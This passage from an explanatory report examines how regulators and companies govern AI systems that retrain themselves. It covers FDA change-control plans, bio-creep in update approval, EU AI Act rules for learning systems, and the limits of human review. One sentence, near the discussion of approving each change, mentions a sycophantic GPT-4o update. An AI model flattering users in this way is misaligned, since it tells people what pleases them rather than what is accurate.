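If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan didn't include prediction or a way to test it. In another example, a manufacturer has to apply again because it made a planned change but judged the result against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

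A plan gives the manufacturer less freedom than Microsoft had with Personalizer, because Microsoft set Personalizer's acceptance rule alone. The manufacturer proposes its own thresholds, but FDA reviewers can reject them before any update takes place. If the reviewers accept them, the manufacturer keeps the evidence for each update in its own records instead of sending the FDA a new application.

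### Updates that software makes by itself

The guidance covers devices that update automatically, including those that learn continuously. The FDA says it "will consider" plans for such updates but describes them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" for what the software may change, and it encourages them to discuss these plans with its staff before applying.

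According to the guidance, the FDA's quality rules require manufacturers to review and approve changes to a device's design. A manufacturer could argue that it approved every automatic update when it approved the protocol, but the guidance doesn't say whether that is enough or whether someone has to approve each version. The answer would matter much more for a device updated every night than for one updated once a year.

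The FDA had scheduled a revision of those quality rules for 2 February 2026 that would replace most of them with ISO 13485, an international standard. The agency described the old and new requirements as substantially similar, so the revision probably doesn't answer the question.

### Failed tests and rollback

If a new version fails its acceptance test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. The FDA wants the protocol to state this. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

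This exception is reasonable if, for example, a hospital supplied corrupted scans. But a second test gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. The FDA also asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will stop their developers from learning too much about the data.

The FDA's guidance gives rollback much less attention than testing and mentions it only in an appendix. There the FDA asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, "if applicable". It also asks how the manufacturer will respond if a new version performs unexpectedly badly. A manufacturer could presumably answer that its engineers would investigate and decide what to do, so the guidance doesn't require software to reverse a bad update automatically.

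### What doctors and patients learn about an update

The guidance is more detailed on informing the device's users, who are usually doctors or other hospital staff. The label should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change how it performs. After an update, the label should describe what changed, how well the device now performs, and which data the manufacturer used. The FDA also asks whether users can read the new label before installing an update, and whether they can decline the update.

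In the appendix, the FDA asks whether the manufacturer will run earlier patients' data through the updated model, and whether it plans to tell people if the result would differ in a clinically meaningful way. This question could matter more to patients than the label, which a patient in intensive care is unlikely to read.

For software like ContaCT, this could reveal a blockage that the previous version missed, and so help some people whom a rollback can't. It would often come too late for a stroke, but it would be more useful for a slow-growing cancer.

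### How small losses add up

Even if a plan specifies a test for every update, performance can slowly decline if the tests allow each version to be slightly worse than the last. Researchers who study drug trials call this *bio-creep*. Feng and colleagues studied it in medical software, where it may be more serious because a new version is far easier to release than a new drug.

Suppose a device has an accuracy score of 0.85, and each update may score up to 0.02 below the version before it. If every update loses the full 0.02, the score falls to 0.65 after ten updates, even though each one passed its test. If the manufacturer instead compares each update with the original version, the first still passes at 0.83, but the second fails because its score of 0.81 is 0.04 below the original.

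This example assumes that the manufacturer can measure accuracy exactly. A real test requires evidence that the loss is within the tolerance, so most accepted updates would lose less than 0.02 and the decline would be slower.

Setting the tolerance to zero would prevent the decline, but it would also block many useful changes, because chance variation makes it hard to prove that an equally good version is no worse at all. Even with a tolerance of 0.02, the manufacturer would have to test each version on about 3,900 patients to give an equally good update an 80% chance of passing. It would need fewer patients if it tested both versions on the same ones.

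A tolerance also allows trade-offs between measures. Feng and colleagues consider an update acceptable if no measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves. In their simulations, the margin was five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity.

This rule can also lead to bio-creep. For example, one update might lower sensitivity by 2.5 points and raise specificity by 1.25, and the next might raise sensitivity by 1.25 points and lower specificity by 2.5. Each update improves one measure and keeps the other within the margin, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

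### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues simulated six ways of deciding which updates to approve. "Blind" approved every update, and "Fixed" approved none. "Reset" compared each update with the latest approved version, and "Baseline" compared it with the original, both using a 5% error rate for each test.

The other two policies, BAC and BABR, compared each candidate with every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, stopping at the first failure. A candidate had to pass all the comparisons, so the error rate didn't need to be divided among them.

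BAC also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any period of 15 rounds. Each set of tests used up part of this allowance, which became available again once those tests fell outside the period. BABR worked similarly but increased the allowance whenever a version proved clearly better than an earlier benchmark, so a manufacturer with a record of real improvements could get updates approved faster.

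Feng and colleagues first tried to make the policies fail. In one simulation, a manufacturer proposed updates for 200 rounds, following the alternating pattern described above. In another, lasting 100 rounds, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. They ran each simulation 50 times. The table shows the average sensitivity of the version in service at the end; the results for specificity were almost the same.

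| Policy | Steadily worsening updates | Updates that rise and fall in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (keeps the original) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | no better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Reset (compares with the latest version) | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline (compares with the original) | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, Reset, which compares each new version with the latest one, approved about ten versions, and sensitivity fell by more than seven points. Comparing new versions with the original limited the loss to about one point.

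In the second simulation, Reset did better than Baseline. The original version was weak, so even after the device had improved a lot, a much worse update could still beat the original. Baseline approved 43 versions on average, many of them worse than versions it had already approved. Reset avoided most of these mistakes, probably because sensitivity and specificity rose and fell together, so a declining version was no better on either measure than the one in service.

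A manufacturer can't know beforehand which of these patterns its updates will follow. Comparing each candidate with every approved version worked well for both.

### What the stricter policies cost

Feng and colleagues also simulated two manufacturers whose updates were mostly good. One retrained the same model on a growing set of patient records for 40 rounds. The other spent 20 rounds proposing versions designed to be four points better than the current one on both measures. This table shows average sensitivity over the whole simulation, which includes the time patients spent waiting for a better version.

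| Policy | Versions approved, growing data | Average sensitivity, growing data | Average sensitivity, large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.0 | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 22.1 | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 4.5 | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| BABR | 3.5 | 82.5% | 75.7% |
| BAC | 3.2 | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| Fixed | 1.0 | 57.4% | 68.2% |

The strictest policies approved few versions but eventually caught up. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95% in the first of these simulations and 80% in the second. A cautious policy may refuse several small improvements and then approve a later version that includes all of them. The paper's text mentions a 4% difference between the final models of BABR and Reset in the simulation with large improvements, but its results table shows that they were almost equal at the end and differed only in their average over time.

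The delay still affects patients. If 1,000 people with the disease had been tested at a steady rate during the simulation with growing data, the device would have detected 922 of them under Blind and 825 under BAC. Most of that gap comes from testing updates at all, since BAC misses only 15 more cases than Reset. That seems a small loss for avoiding a seven-point decline when updates are bad. These figures depend heavily on how fast the simulated models improved, so the gap for a real device could be much larger or smaller.

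BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without becoming very slow to approve improvements. If the limit on bad approvals covered the device's whole lifetime, the manufacturer would eventually use up its allowance. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### When patients or medical practice change

These results assume that the patients and the data stay much the same. In a final set of simulations, performance rose and fell over time. Every proposed version was worse on average than the one in service, but in the hardest case it was better at certain moments. BAC sometimes tested an update at one of those moments and approved it. Average sensitivity over the simulation was 68.7% with BAC, compared with 71.2% for a device that never changed.

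A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier error limits hold only when the data distribution stays the same, and studies policies for approving updates when it shifts. The distribution could shift when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different group of patients.

Measuring real performance can also be difficult. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for early cancer whose manufacturer may have to wait up to 30 months for a diagnosis to confirm a result. Meanwhile, the result may change what doctors and patients do. An automatic gate would then have to rely on old records or on a quicker, less reliable measure.

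### Do FDA plans prevent bio-creep?

The FDA recommends that manufacturers compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Making both comparisons is stricter than either Reset or Baseline, and it would stop the decline from 0.85 to 0.65. It is also a better safeguard than the Azure Personalizer rule, which compared new settings only with the current ones.

Comparing each new version with both the original and the last version can still miss a gradual decline if the device has improved since its authorisation. Suppose the original scored 0.70, later updates raised the score to 0.80, and a new version may score no more than 0.02 below either the original or the last version. Six more updates could each lower the score by 0.02, taking it to 0.68, and all six would pass both comparisons. Comparison with every approved version would stop the second of these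 updates, because its score of 0.76 is 0.04 below the best version's.

In an appendix to the guidance, the FDA comes closer to this stricter standard. It asks how the manufacturer will show equal or better performance than "previously validated versions, including the original version". If FDA reviewers insist on a comparison with all those versions, they would be applying the stricter standard. However, this is one of a list of example questions, and not all of them apply to every device.

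The guidance also leaves the tolerance and the error rate to each plan. The FDA asks for a statistical analysis of each planned change, but it doesn't recommend a limit on the total number of errors over a series of updates, like the one in BAC. This matters most when updates are frequent. The decline in the first example would take ten years with yearly updates, and someone would probably notice it. With weekly updates it would take ten weeks, which might be too short for the manufacturer to find out whether the device's diagnoses had been right.

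When a manufacturer uses a device with a plan as the predicate for a new device, the U.S. Code allows the new device to be compared only with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A slow decline in one product therefore can't automatically lower the standard for the next. This rule may also help competitors. Feng and colleagues note that manufacturers have sometimes changed products repeatedly because rivals struggle to compare their own products with a benchmark that keeps changing.

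The benchmark can still move when a manufacturer applies to the FDA again, because a newly cleared version that includes changes made under the plan can become a predicate too. FDA reviewers may then notice a decline, much as in the periodic reviews Feng and colleagues suggest. But the FDA says it only needs to understand the device's current characteristics and performance, and it doesn't intend to re-examine whether each change made under the plan was adequate.

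## EU law and human oversight when no person approves each change

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also lets a company plan changes to its software in advance. The FDA can reject a manufacturer's plan before the first update, but the Act leaves many companies to assess their own plans. Its most detailed requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, which include software used in hiring, education and credit scoring.

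A hypothetical vendor sells a hiring tool to a retail chain that gets 1,000 applications a week and has 100 interview slots. The tool ranks the applicants, invites the top 100 and rejects the rest. Every Sunday, software retrains the policy on the past year's applications and installs the new version if it passes an automatic gate. Nobody at either company approves each new version. The EU AI Act calls the vendor the *provider* and the chain the *deployer*, and gives them different duties.

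### When the rules start to apply

The hiring tool doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The amendments didn't change the rules on learning systems, logging or human oversight.

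The Act will cover tools already on sale by then only if their design changes significantly after that date, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amending regulation doesn't specify whether weekly retraining changes a tool's design. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which excludes changes planned in the tool's first official assessment. But a tool that predates the rules may never have had that assessment. If retraining doesn't count as a significant design change, a vendor that starts selling in November 2027 could replace its policy every week for years without meeting the requirements.

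### Which changes need a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. A *substantial modification* requires a new one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the definition in Article 3(23). A change after the system goes on sale is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

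1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

*Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, has a rule specifically for systems that keep learning. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. According to *Recital 128*, also on the Commission's site, the provider must also have assessed the change during the initial assessment.

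The vendor can't know what next spring's policy will look like. It can only settle the retraining procedure in advance and set limits on the results. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) interprets the rule in this way, so a change that goes beyond the assessed limits would lose its protection. CERRE is a think tank, and several of its corporate members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. The paper discusses several changes to a similar hiring tool:

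| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on recent applications of the same kind | Probably not, if the results stay within the assessed limits |
| Using the tool for promotions as well, with attendance records and video analysis | Likely |
| Using it for every job instead of only entry-level ones | Unclear |
| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off | Unclear |
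| Replacing the general-purpose AI model inside the tool | Depends on whether the first assessment covered it |

An employer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified tool and takes on the vendor's duties. It therefore has good reason to find out which settings it can change without making a substantial modification. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this when CERRE published its paper in June 2026.

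A limited release is also hard to classify. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on sale, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. CERRE points out that companies routinely send some users to an updated version to compare it with the current one, and that the Act is unclear about how to treat this. A vendor that tries each new policy on 5% of applicants first, which is usually the safer choice, may face more legal uncertainty than one that switches everyone at once.

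### Who sets the limits

Under Article 43, the provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. The provider therefore proposes the limits, judges whether they are adequate, and runs the gate that applies them. CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice. Wide limits spare the provider later assessments, and a public authority might not see those limits until it investigated a problem. The Commission can require outside assessment for these systems if self-assessment proves ineffective.

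The EU rule bases its limits on the first assessment rather than the latest version, which helps prevent bio-creep. But the limits also have to suit the amount of data. The Act sets no numerical standard for equal treatment, so suppose the vendor requires the invitation rate for women to be at least 80% of the rate for men. If 500 women and 500 men apply each week, a tool that treats them equally will fall below 80% by chance in about 12% of weeks. The vendor could instead test each new version on a fifth of the past year's applications, kept out of training. With 10,400 applications, that test would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would measure only how the policy treats last year's applicants.

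### Feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the example of a screening tool that receives outcome data only for the people it advanced.

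The retail chain's tool has this problem. If it underrates people with career breaks, it rejects them, and the chain gets no record of how they would have performed. Retraining on the chain's records repeats the mistake, and a gate that uses the same records approves the retrained policy.

Exploration could help. The employer could give 95 interviews to the highest-ranked applicants and draw the other five at random from the remaining 905. Each of those 905 would have a 0.55% chance of an interview, so the inverse propensity estimator would count each of the five interviews as 181 applicants. If a fifth of the 905 had career breaks, the employer would interview about 52 of them a year through the draw. That might reveal a large error, but not a small one. The employer would also have to explain to some applicants why someone ranked below them got an interview by lottery.

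### Records and monitoring after sale

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks or substantial modifications. Vendors and employers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The hiring tool could use 26 different policies in that time. Article 12 doesn't specifically require the vendor to record which policy produced each ranking, but without that record nobody could determine which applicants a faulty policy had rejected.

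The vendor must also monitor the tool after sale. The Act's recitals (also on artificialintelligenceact.eu) describe this monitoring as key to dealing with the risks of systems that keep learning. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, so vendors of hiring tools may have only three months to use them before the requirements apply.

If the vendor finds through monitoring that the tool no longer complies, the vendor must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A malfunction that breaches EU laws protecting fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination laws, counts as a *serious incident*, and the vendor must report it to the authorities. The vendor would presumably still have to report it after restoring the previous policy.

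Rollback is one way to correct a fault, but the Act doesn't require it. Article 15 says only that providers may use measures such as backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust. The newsletter recommends that providers write down what the system will do when it fails (for example, return to an earlier version or pass cases to a person), whom it will notify, and how accurate it should be in the meantime. It also warns that providers can't assume an untested fallback will work.

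By the time of a rollback on the third Sunday, the faulty policy would have ranked 3,000 people. The employer could rank their applications again with the restored policy. The FDA raises a similar option when it asks manufacturers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data. The Act has no specific rule requiring the employer to redo the rankings, and the jobs may already be filled by then.

### Who can stop the tool

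*Article 14* requires the vendor to design the tool so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The employer's staff must be able to monitor it, ignore or reverse its outputs, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The vendor must also enable staff to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

These powers concern the tool's operation and its outputs. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve a new policy, and it doesn't expressly give the employer the power to restore an old one. If the policy runs on the vendor's servers, a recruiter may be able to stop the ranking while the vendor keeps retraining. The recruiter could reject this week's results but might have to ask the vendor to restore last week's policy. An employer that wants the power to freeze updates or roll them back should put it in the contract. The employer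 also needs a plan for handling the 1,000 applications that arrive in the week after someone stops the tool.

Article 26 requires the employer to tell the applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, but does not require it to tell them that the policy changed on Sunday.

### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to the hiring tool. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. One exception is when the person has given explicit consent, but they can then ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

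Article 22 covers the decision to reject an applicant, not the decision to install a new policy. It would therefore still apply if an engineer approved every policy but the tool rejected people by itself. If a recruiter properly considered every application, Article 22 generally wouldn't apply, even if the policy used to rank them changed each week without approval.

However, the recruiter's review has to be more than a formality. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An employer whose recruiters simply accept the tool's ranking may therefore still fall under Article 22.

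### The case for approving each change

Neither law requires a person to approve each new policy, but an employer or vendor could choose to require it. One reason is accountability, since applicants, managers and courts could ask the named person who signed off on Sunday's policy why it went into service. With an automatic gate, the vendor can answer that the policy passed, and the people who chose the thresholds may have left the company.

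A person may also notice harm that no metric records. Suppose a new policy ranks applicants lower if they have worked only during school hours. The vendor's checks by sex and age might stay within their limits, but someone who read the 50 applications that fell furthest in rank could spot the pattern within an hour. Some of OpenAI's testers had similar doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, although people still approved it.

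### How well people review automated recommendations

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded from earlier research that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. The policies can therefore make matters worse by giving false reassurance about a faulty algorithm and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person overseeing it. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review this justification.

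Later experiments support Green's doubts. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, people chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people also favoured it in up to 90% of cases. The recommendations influenced even some people who considered them poor.

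Training may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases, but for half of them the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. The doctors offered the flawed advice scored 73% on average, and the others scored 85%.

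These experiments tested decisions about individual people, which is a different task from approving a policy. An engineer may have more time and better statistics than a recruiter with a pile of applications. But an engineer who sees only a summary and a passing score is also being asked to agree with a recommendation, and has even less information than the recruiter to challenge it.

### What the arithmetic allows

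A news site that updates its policy 288 times a day would need a reviewer on duty at all times to approve every update. This would take more than four full-time employees, and the reviewer on duty would have at most five minutes for each decision.

Reviewing policies is harder when harmful ones are rare. Suppose one policy in 500 is harmful, and a reviewer catches 70% of the harmful ones but wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 policies, which arrive in three and a half days, the reviewer will on average reject 1.4 harmful policies and 20 good ones, so about 93% of the rejections will be mistakes. A reviewer who learns this will probably reject fewer policies, including fewer harmful ones.

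The hiring tool needs only 52 approvals a year, so a reviewer could spend a day on each. This review is probably worthwhile if the reviewer looks at evidence the gate doesn't use, such as the applications whose rank changed most, and can refuse a policy without having to prove that it is harmful. The approval adds little if the reviewer looks only at the gate's own scores.

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a user's post on the Commission's Futurium forum, distinguishes between documenting that oversight took place and showing what it involved. A useful record would include what the reviewer saw, which version they reviewed, and whether they could realistically have refused it. The vendor could also test its reviewers by occasionally submitting a deliberately damaged policy, as Qin and colleagues did with their robot's gate, and counting how often the reviewers catch it.

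### Other ways to divide authority

**People can approve the rules instead of each policy.** The AI Act and the FDA's change plans both work this way. Approving rules takes far less time than approving every policy, and people can debate a threshold before anyone has an interest in a particular result. But the approval may mean little if the rules are someone else's defaults, as they were for Personalizer's customers. Rules also cover only the harms that people foresaw when writing them.

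They can also miss harm that arises from combining parts that are each reasonable. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a proposal from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, describes lending models that subtract points when their estimates for an applicant are uncertain. Suppose two people both deserve a score of 70, but the model subtracts 4 points from the one with a long credit history and 10 from the one with a short history. With a cut-off of 63, only the first gets a loan. A check that applicants with equal final scores receive equal treatment passes every time, even though people with short histories are refused more often. A hiring tool that subtracts points for uncertainty about unusual careers could have the same effect.

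CERRE describes a similar problem in a hypothetical hospital, where one program's risk scores help set the alarm thresholds of another. A planned update to the first program can make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second. The people who approve the rules therefore need to include checks on the combined result and review the rules at fixed intervals.

**The software can install small changes automatically and send larger ones to a person for review.** For example, it might install a new policy automatically if the policy changes no more than five of the 100 places on a test shortlist. But ten updates that each change four places could replace up to 40. To prevent this, the software should compare each new policy with the last one that a person reviewed, so that the second such update could trigger a review. Even then, a small change can do serious harm, because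 a policy that changes only two places could remove the only two blind applicants from the shortlist.

**The operator can limit how often the policy is updated, to allow time to see how each version performs.** If the retail chain assesses new employees after six months, a tool that updates weekly will have changed its policy about 26 times before anyone knows whether the first version chose well. With two updates a year, the chain could use each set of results before the next change. The policy in use would be older, which may be acceptable in hiring but not on a news site, where policies go out of date within days. The limit also has to exempt rollbacks, or a faulty policy would stay in use until the next permitted date.

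**Automatic updates can stop after a rollback until a person has investigated.** Otherwise the next policy might learn the same fault from the same data. People then spend their time where there is already a sign of trouble. But if the hiring tool's trigger were the noisy weekly comparison of men and women, it would halt a fair policy about every eight weeks, and staff might get used to restarting it without investigating. A halt also does nothing about harm that the trigger doesn't measure.

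The Santander proposal combines several of these ideas. People approve numbered versions of the rules and decide conflicts that the software refers to them, and a system's freedom to act grows while it complies and shrinks after a violation. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues have only simulated parts of the design. They expect it to work only if every important action passes through the controls and the monitoring is fast enough to prevent serious harm. Hiring would often not meet the second condition, because a tool could gain six months of extra freedom before the employer had assessed the first people it chose.
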